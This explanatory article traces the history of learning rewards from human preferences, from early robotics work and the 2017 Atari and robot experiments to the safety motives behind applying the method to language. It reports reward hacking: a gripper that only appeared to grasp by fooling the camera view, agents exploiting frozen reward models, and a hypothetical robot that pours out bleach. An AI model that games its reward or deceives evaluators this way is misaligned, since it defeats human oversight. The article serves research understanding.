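# How learning rewards from human preferences moved from Atari and simulated robots to summarisation and instruction following

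## What does it mean to learn a reward from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of what the system does and say which they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns from their answers to score any behaviour, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. Between 2019 and 2022 an overlapping group at OpenAI applied it to language models, training them first to continue short texts, then to summarise, and then to follow instructions of any kind. It became a standard step in making AI assistants. Most of the method's parts predate 2017. The statistical rule at its centre dates from 1952, and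 robotics researchers were already training simulated machines on comparisons in 2011.

### Reinforcement learning, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. For example, a simulated one-legged robot might have to learn to hop forward. Many times a second, it receives an observation (the angles and speeds of its joints) and sends out an action (how hard each motor pushes). The robot's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action, given the observation. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, such as the robot's current forward speed. The training algorithm changes the policy to make actions that lead to a high total reward more probable. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward has no influence on the resulting policy.

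A reward for hopping is easy to write because the simulator records every position and velocity, and a short formula over them is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the contrasting example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures cleanliness. Suppose the designer counts the objects that the camera detects on the table and rewards a falling count. The robot can then collect the full reward by sweeping the crockery onto the floor or pointing the camera at the wall. A penalty for broken plates would discourage the sweeping, but not other exploits such as moving the camera.

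A similar problem arises in medicine. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes an example that Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues raised in 2012, in which a reward function for choosing treatments must assign a number to the patient's death. Any such number is fairly arbitrary, and only trial and error will show how it changes the treatments the policy selects.

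The same terms apply to text. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a pretrained one has already learned to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, as Yang describes in the Stanford lecture slides *Learning from Human Feedback*. The model's input and output are tokens, which are short units such as a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model is a policy because it gives a probability to every possible next token, and its actions are the tokens.

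### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

When nobody can write down the reward, people can provide the information in other forms. The oldest is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and a computer records it. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two uses of such recordings. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning first estimates a reward from the recorded behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward.

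Both need somebody who can do the task. A person cannot easily steer a simulated body that has many joints and does not resemble a human one. Demonstrating a task is even harder with swarms of small robots, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag explained in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). The goal concerns the swarm as a whole, so the expert usually does not know what any single robot should do, and could not demonstrate it even if she did.

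Judging a task takes less skill than performing it. A trainer can watch the agent and rate each action, say with minus one, zero or plus one. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report a 2018 experiment in which agents trained this way became better at the task than their trainers. The weakness of ratings is that their meaning is unclear. The survey also covers the work of a research group that argued in 2017 that a trainer's feedback depends on how well the agent is already doing, so a clumsy step forward earns praise on the first day but not on the tenth. If that is right, no fixed function maps behaviour to ratings, and a network fitted to them will reflect the trainer's changing expectations. Different trainers also use the same scale differently. In slides, Yang calls direct human judgements noisy and miscalibrated, and recommends pairwise comparisons for that reason.

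When comparing, a person sees two samples of behaviour and picks the better one, without needing a scale. Christiano and colleagues report, as an observation from running their experiments, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. Akrour and colleagues order the options from most to least demanding for the expert: attaching a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts.

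Choosing between two samples demands little of a person but provides little information, at most one bit per choice. The choice doesn't show whether the winner was much better or only slightly better, or whether either sample was any good. An expert may also dislike a long run because of one fragment, as Akrour and colleagues noted in 2011, but her choice doesn't show which fragment.

### The Bradley-Terry model

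To get from a pile of such answers to a reward, one needs a rule that links scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in the journal *Biometrika* in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Every item has a hidden score, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person picks one item over the other. In the robot setting the items are short clips of behaviour, and the score R of a clip is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to its individual steps. For clips A and B:

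P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The second form is the logistic function of the difference R_A − R_B. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the difference grows.

If a reward model gives behaviour A a score of 2 and behaviour B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probability is still 73%. Comparisons therefore fix only the differences between scores, and the model has no natural zero. A high score means that a behaviour is better than the alternatives people saw, but doesn't guarantee that it is good.

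Multiplying the scores does change the probability, which rises to 88% when they are 4 and 2. The size of the gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one clip over the other. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

Fitting the network means finding rewards that make the recorded answers probable. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

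loss = −[μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A)]

and which the training algorithm adds up over the whole set. Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if she chose B, and both are one half if she called it a tie. With scores of 2 and 1, the choice of A costs −log 0.73, or 0.31. The choice of B costs −log 0.27, or 1.31. The correction that follows is also larger in the second case. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.27 when the person makes the expected choice and 0.73 when she makes the unexpected one, so answers that contradict the current scores move them most. A tie pulls the two scores together.

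The rule is useful for training agents for two reasons. First, it extends to pairs nobody has compared. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then A scores two points above C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Second, the network learns a reward for every step, although people only judged whole clips, because steps that repeatedly appear in winning clips get higher values. Reinforcement learning can then use those values exactly as it would use a reward from a simulator.

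The rule also assumes that all behaviour can be ranked on a single scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It treats disagreement as noise. If half the labellers (the people paid to make the comparisons) firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if everybody were indifferent. Finally, it assumes that people almost never make mistakes when the gap between scores is wide, which underestimates how often tired people err. The 2017 paper corrects for this with a small allowance for random answers.

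### Preference-based learning before 2017

The first system in this line, *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008), learned from ratings. People trained a program to play Tetris by sending positive and negative signals as they watched it. The program fitted a model of the trainer's signals and then chose the action it predicted would get the highest signal. It looked no further ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already weighed the consequences. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and Knox and Stone estimated that it learned an order of magnitude faster than the best programs trained without a teacher. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reports that the trainers, some of them from outside computer science, needed about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of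 training.

Two papers at the same conference in Athens in 2011 introduced the use of comparisons. One of them, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, compared actions. In a given state, the algorithm tries each action, follows the current policy to the end of the task, and ranks the actions by how the runs turn out. It learns to rank the actions available in each state, and this ranking replaces a numerical reward. The same four researchers formalised the approach in a 2012 journal paper. One test problem in the 2011 paper was a simulated course of cancer treatment with four possible drug doses. No expert ranked the actions, and the algorithm relied on a reward function it already had. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli pointed out this limitation in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012).

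The other Athens paper, on swarm robots, has a design much closer to what came later. Akrour and colleagues had a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors run through a maze for 2,000 time steps, after which an expert ranked the whole run against earlier ones. The expert was simulated by a formula that favoured whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner. A clustering algorithm sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into fewer than a thousand typical situations, and each run was represented by the share of time spent in each. The learned score was a weighted sum of these shares, with weights chosen to reproduce the expert's rankings. Between rankings, the computer tested new policies against the learned score and submitted only the most promising to the expert. The robot reached the end of the maze after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when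 the search used the expert's preferences directly. This reduction is the main argument for learning a reward, since the score can replace the expert during most of the search.

When the expert answers so few questions, the choice of question matters. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept the weighted sum but changed how the computer picks the next run to show. For each candidate, the computer takes all the weightings that fit the answers so far, splits them into those that favour the candidate and those that favour the best earlier run, and estimates how good the winner would be in each case. It then shows the candidate with the highest expected result. The paper tested this on a car that must climb a hill, described by its position and speed, and on a twelve-month version of the cancer problem, described by tumour size and toxicity. After about fifteen comparisons, again made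 by a formula in place of a human expert, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's demonstration.

Wilson and colleagues asked the expert to compare shorter runs. Each query showed two runs from the same starting state, ten steps long in most tasks and 300 in a bicycle simulation, where 300 steps last a few seconds. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like it. From the answers they inferred the target policy's parameters, which were weights on features of the state, and they did not learn a reward function. Their model of the expert uses a normal distribution where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, and in both models the expert errs more often when the two runs are hard to tell apart. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In the experiments,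 on four standard benchmark problems, a program that knew the target policy answered the queries.

In 2014, Akrour and colleagues returned to a linear score and to comparisons of whole runs, with the user ranking each new run against the best so far. A grid of 25 cells took 30 comparisons, a simulated bicycle with four state variables took 15, and balancing a pole on a cart took two. A real robot, the 58-centimetre humanoid Nao, learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand after 10 comparisons when the task had 13 states and 24 when it had 20. The quality of human judgements depends partly on what people are shown. When the program assumed that its user was unreliable, it learned more slowly and kept showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart, and the simulated user then made more errors.

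None of these systems came near the scale of an Atari game, partly because of the form of their rewards. Christiano and colleagues describe the later Akrour systems as limited to small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, with rewards linear in hand-coded features. That description fits the pole-balancing task, where the designers laid nine bell-shaped features over the state space. It is less accurate for the 2011 and 2012 systems, which built their features by clustering sensor data from the robot's own log. The number of clusters grows exponentially with the precision of the clustering and with the dimension of the sensor data, which for a game screen would be tens of thousands of pixels. Akrour and colleagues named this growth as their main limitation.

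Human time was the other constraint. A deep network that learns a game by reinforcement needs hundreds or thousands of hours of play, which is too much for a person to rate. This rules out methods that learn only while a trainer is giving feedback. Comparing whole runs is also slow, because the expert has to watch from start to finish to provide one bit of information. A few dozen bits can be enough to set a short list of weights, but a network that works from raw images has far more weights to set, so the comparisons had to become both more numerous and much quicker to make. Christiano and colleagues estimated that short clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour experiments for less than ten times the human time.

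## What did the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots show?

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly on tasks that already had a reward, such as the score in an Atari game. They hid this reward from the agent during training, let the agent learn the goal from people's choices alone, and then used the reward to measure its performance. On simulated robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as those given the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed.

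### How the training worked

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the reward model (the paper's "reward predictor") gave to each step. The second picked pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sent them to labellers. The third fitted the reward model to the labellers' answers and sent the updated model back to the first. The policy therefore kept training while labellers watched clips, and later clips showed behaviour learned from earlier answers.

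Each clip lasted one to two seconds, or 25 time steps in the Atari games. The labeller pressed a key for left, right, tie or "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" pairs and fitted the reward model to the other answers using the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues found that shorter clips saved hardly any labelling time, because labellers needed some time to understand what was going on. Longer clips took more time to judge and gave less information per frame.

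To allow for careless mistakes, the training calculation included a 10% chance that an answer was random. If the scores imply a probability P that the labeller picks clip A, the adjusted prediction is 0.9P + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. Suppose the scores give A a 99.9% chance and the labeller picks B by mistake. The adjustment reduces the loss for that answer from 6.9 to 3.0, so a single mistake distorts the reward model less.

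Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the labeller. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeller's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions differed most, because the labeller's answers on those pairs were expected to improve the models more.

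Because the reward changed throughout training as new answers came in, the researchers used policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had already worked with changing rewards in other research. They trained the robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates how much reward usually follows from a situation and makes an action more probable if it leads to more than that. They kept the standard settings for both, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for varied behaviour, which they adjusted because an agent that explores too little can miss a change in the reward.

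Labellers gave the most feedback early on. A quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the Atari comparisons showed an untrained policy acting at random. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time. For Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labelled comparisons, so that those showing new behaviour carried enough weight.

### Hiding the goal from the agent

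Information on the screen can reveal a game's goal even without the reward, so Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all the Atari games. They also blacked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

Episode endings are a less obvious source of information. Many simulated tasks stop when the agent fails, for example when a robot falls over. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, an ending usually marks success or failure, and a designer has to choose the ending conditions by hand for each task. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives one point for every step. An agent that maximises this reward will still learn to stay upright, because falling ends the episode and stops the points. Staying upright would then be wrongly attributed to human feedback, when it resulted from the ending condition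 the simulator's designer chose.

The researchers therefore removed these endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for falling or leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal of this, so it experienced one continuous game. The researchers also dropped the usual penalty for large motor forces from the robots' true rewards, because people cannot see those forces in a video.

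### Simulated robots

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a one-legged robot (the Hopper) or a four-legged one (the Ant) move to the right. Most labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per comparison, and each robot or Atari experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. One of the paper's authors did the labelling for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short.

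The labellers' instructions were quite specific. For the Hopper, they were to judge clips first by how the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break ties by height. The experiments therefore tested whether choices between clips can convey a goal that the researchers had already written down. They did not test whether the method can discover what people want when nobody has spelled it out.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues ran the same training with a synthetic judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward. Agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic judge's to equally efficient.

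With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which makes the task easier to learn. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that differences in reward scale or in the entropy bonus might also explain the result.

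On the Ant task, human feedback worked clearly better than feedback from the synthetic judge. Labellers had instructions to prefer an Ant that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both or neither were upright. This is an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps that help an agent reach its goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less than the labellers' choices.

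### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. The reward model took four screen images at a time as input, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Each labeller had to play the game for five minutes first, because a short clip makes little sense to someone who has never played. The 5,500 pairs of clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps an agent took, or about half a percent.

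With the synthetic judge, the agents matched or came close to agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close to that performance but learned more slowly. They never matched it in Space Invaders and Breakout, although they often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

Human comparisons usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall arose because labellers made mistakes, disagreed with each other about the same run, and labelled at an uneven pace, so that many comparisons could come from one narrow phase of training.

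Human feedback failed in Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The agent never completed the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, is blunter than the paper and says that the method failed completely in Qbert and Breakout.

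In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true score. The player earns points by overtaking other cars, but an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes any, so it learns little from the score. The labellers preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing others, so the agent could learn to overtake in easier steps.

The human-feedback results come from one run per task, while the other curves average five runs for robots and three for Atari. One run is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning can succeed or fail depending on the random numbers at the start. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes an independent attempt to rebuild the system. Settings that had appeared to work on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in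 one of three repeat runs. His code repository, *learning from human preferences*, lists successful training on Pong with synthetic comparisons and on a version of Enduro with human ones. These successes support the claim that the method works, but do little to confirm the exact gaps between human and synthetic feedback in the original curves.

### Teaching new behaviour

The method is most useful when no reward exists, so Christiano and colleagues also chose three behaviours to teach and labelled the comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. A two-legged robot called the Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to drive level with other cars for much of the game, though changes in the background confused it.

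These behaviours have no true score, so the evidence for them is video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the backflip with one trained on a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation and gave extra credit for height and other quantities. It produced a backflip that they judged much less elegant. The agent that learned from comparisons had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

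Human labour already cost about as much as computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent took a day on a rented machine and cost about $25, while 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Their estimate covers a single successful run and excludes the cost of getting the system to work. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months while reproducing the work.

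### Which parts of the method mattered

To see what each part contributed, Christiano and colleagues removed or changed one at a time and trained again with synthetic comparisons.

Choosing pairs by disagreement was unreliable, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. On the robot tasks, using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

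In another test, the researchers trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. An exact score contains more information than a choice, but comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes the totals hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

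Training went badly when all the comparisons were collected at the start. An untrained policy behaves almost at random, so early comparisons cover only a small part of the game. As the policy improves, it reaches situations on which the reward model has had no feedback. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, which produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, and so hit the ball back and forth endlessly in the same pattern.

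Leike and colleagues explain that this happens because, when feedback stops early, the reward model scores some unfamiliar situations too highly and the agent learns to seek them out. If comparisons had continued, a labeller could have seen a long volley next to a clip of a won point and chosen the won point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

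### The gripper that appeared to grasp

Continued feedback doesn't help if the labeller misjudges the clip. In its post, OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that people were watching from a single camera angle and could not see the gap between the gripper and the object.

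The reward model was wrong about the task in both the Pong and gripper cases. In Pong, it gave high scores to behaviour that a labeller would have rejected, whereas labellers approved of the gripper behaviour that it scored highly. More comparisons from the same camera would therefore have strengthened the gripper mistake. DeepMind (2020) uses the gripper to illustrate how errors in human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate.

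OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what information the labellers lacked. The post shows an animation of the robot but gives no figures for how often the behaviour occurred.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons help little when an agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, points are so rare that two clips of a beginner's play usually contain none. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by having the agent learn first from recordings of an expert. Demonstrations also convey more information per hour than comparisons, which provide only a few hundred bits.

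The team, which included three of the 2017 paper's authors, used nine games. Six came from the earlier experiments, and the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are hard to explore by trial and error. A professional game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game.

Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with deep Q-learning from demonstrations. Its network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Before the agent starts to play, the algorithm trains the network to rate an expert's demonstrated actions above the alternatives. The agent then improves on this policy using a reward model that learns from comparisons. In some runs, the program created extra comparisons without a labeller by pairing clips of the agent's early play with the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

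The researchers also dropped the ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement among its members slowed training and worked no better than choosing them at random. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours, but most runs used a synthetic judge.

The table gives average scores for the expert, for agents trained on a full set of synthetic comparisons plus the automatic ones, and for agents trained with the same demonstrations and the true score.

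| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did worse than agents trained on the true score in seven games and better in Pong and Private Eye. The true score had an advantage because it gave feedback on every step, while the preference comparisons covered less than 1% of steps.

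About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone led to no progress, and they also helped greatly in Hero and Qbert. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They hurt performance in Enduro because the expert was not very good at the game.

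Trained on synthetic comparisons without demonstrations, the new algorithm scored about 1,600 in Enduro, while the 2017 agent had scored zero. This suggests that human feedback worked better than synthetic comparisons in Enduro in 2017 partly because the 2017 algorithm explored poorly.

Hiding episode endings had a drawback in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because running out of air carried only a small penalty and the agent more than made up for it by using the extra time to shoot enemies. Comparisons also conveyed poorly how large the reward was for bringing divers to the surface, because a judge who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10.

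Human feedback worked better than the synthetic judge's only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, but in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge human feedback was clearly worse. Labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to help the agent also made it play worse. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Human feedback therefore does not reliably provide the kind of reward shaping that had helped with the Ant and Enduro.

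Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model stops learning. They took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its scores. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the beginning, it did not do significantly better in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

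Timing was part of the cause. The reward models matched the true score closely across 1,000 steps but less closely across 25, so they could give credit slightly too early or too late. In some games an agent can exploit this by repeatedly reaching the point that earns the credit without completing the action that should follow.

When the reward model kept learning, the same kind of exploitation appeared only briefly. The score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, especially if the comparisons contained many errors, but new comparisons soon included the bad behaviour and lowered its reward. This worked even though the reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time before learning from a new set of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, and concluded that regular feedback during training effectively prevented it in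 Atari games.

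## Why did the researchers move from simulated robots to language?

Simulated robots and Atari games were convenient for testing, but the group cared more about tasks whose goals nobody can write as a formula. Between 2016 and 2019, its members published several arguments that people would have to explain and judge such goals in words. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, produced good enough text for them to try this. By then, language researchers had spent four years training text generators with reinforcement learning for other reasons. OpenAI's first language experiments used parts of both lines of work.

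### Objectives that are wrong or too costly to check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, which it defines as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. One cause of accidents is a wrong objective. A designer might notice that a good cleaning robot uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach. The robot could then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

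Another cause is an objective that is right but takes too long to check. The designer may want to know how happy the user would be after examining the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the agent its true reward on a small fraction of its steps and training a model to predict the rest. As a simple version, they proposed an agent that learns Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals. The 2017 experiments were similar to this proposal but used comparisons instead of reward values.

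The 2016 paper also anticipated some problems with learned rewards. A reward function learned over many inputs may give extremely high values to a few strange ones, which an agent can then seek out. Freezing the reward model before training the agent stops the agent from influencing it but also prevents anyone from correcting it, as the Atari experiments with frozen reward models later showed.

Language hardly appears in this argument. The closest example is a robot that learns to ask people "is the room clean?" because asking is an easier way to find out than inspecting the room in detail.

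### Tasks that people cannot judge alone

In 2018 the researchers turned to tasks that people can't perform or judge without help, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting years to see the results would make learning very slow, and using a quick substitute such as user satisfaction can lead the system to manipulate its users.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model being trained, and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

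Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The models train by playing against each other to win, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In one of their examples, two models are asked where the user should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first then argues that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought about passports beforehand, but only because each argument is a sentence.

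Neither team could yet run its proposal with people and models talking to each other. The amplification experiments used five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split each problem into smaller ones. The model learned these problems almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. These results are encouraging for the training procedure, but the experiments could not show whether people can split real questions usefully. Christiano and colleagues noted that on realistic tasks, imitating the person's part might require a high-quality language model.

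The debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents each revealed a few pixels to a classifier that acted as the judge, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues called debate in natural language their eventual goal, but they considered dialogue systems still far below human performance.

Both proposals also needed a reward model that could judge text. Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, so a model trained with the 2017 method would judge most of them. The amplification team expected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the assisted person's judgements, then train the model to maximise it. Learning rewards for text would therefore be useful whichever proposal worked.

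### The reward-modelling agenda at DeepMind

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) set out a research programme that used reward models to create agents that behave as their users intend. The reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to achieve it. Separating these two steps lets researchers inspect the goal separately from the behaviour, and replace the agent with a more capable one without teaching the goal again.

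The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues said the second assumption can fail when the answer is only yes or no, because checking it can be as hard as finding it. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

They proposed recursive reward modelling for results that a person cannot evaluate alone. In this method, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge an agent on a harder one. If the harder task were writing a fantasy novel, the user would have to read the whole book to give one piece of feedback, so helper agents would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper also learns through reward modelling, but its job is narrow enough for a person to judge. OpenAI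 worked on one of these jobs, summarisation, in 2019 and 2020.

Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. The helpers must also check every aspect of the writing, since the writing agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues described the scheme as a form of amplification, and the two ideas were similar enough that a commenter on the forum post *New safety research agenda* asked whether the DeepMind proposal contained anything new.

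Language was one of ten approaches that the DeepMind paper listed for making reward models work on harder tasks. It had several attractions:

- A reward model could take a written instruction as part of its input, so that one model covers many tasks.
- People find it natural to give feedback in words, and a system could translate their remarks into training data.
- They could describe a bad outcome before it happens, such as an email that an assistant must never send. Comparisons only cover behaviour that the agent has already shown.
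- Researchers might understand a reward model more easily if it represented abstract ideas in language.

These suggestions came without experiments. The successes Leike and colleagues could cite came from Atari games, simulated movement and gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares.

### The reasons given in 2019

In February 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, argued that aligning AI with human values requires experiments on people. It complained that safety research often stayed with simple tasks in video games, robotics or gridworlds (quoted in the forum post *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*). Problems on the human side might appear only when people discuss questions of value in ordinary language. For example, people can judge an action differently depending on whether the question contains the word "morally" (OpenAI,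 *AI safety needs social scientists*), a bias that choosing between two clips of a hopping robot cannot reveal.

The first experiments on text followed later that year. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) cited amplification, debate and the DeepMind agenda as cases where an agent must communicate back to a human to get better supervision. They called reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe for real tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, says the aim was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

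The same paper gives a second reason, unrelated to safety. Many language tasks have too few worked examples for supervised training, and the available automatic scores measure quality badly. That reason alone could have justified the project, even without an interest in debate or amplification.

Irving and colleagues named natural language as their goal in May 2018, nine months before GPT-2 appeared. This timing supports the safety motive but does not rule out others, because researchers choose which of their reasons to publish. Christiano defended the work at more length in 2023, after critics had questioned its effect on safety.

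### What pretraining changed

The Atari agents of 2017 started with random weights, but labellers could still compare their untrained play. An untrained text generator produces strings of unrelated tokens, so labellers would have no reason to prefer one string to another, and training on comparisons alone would fail, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

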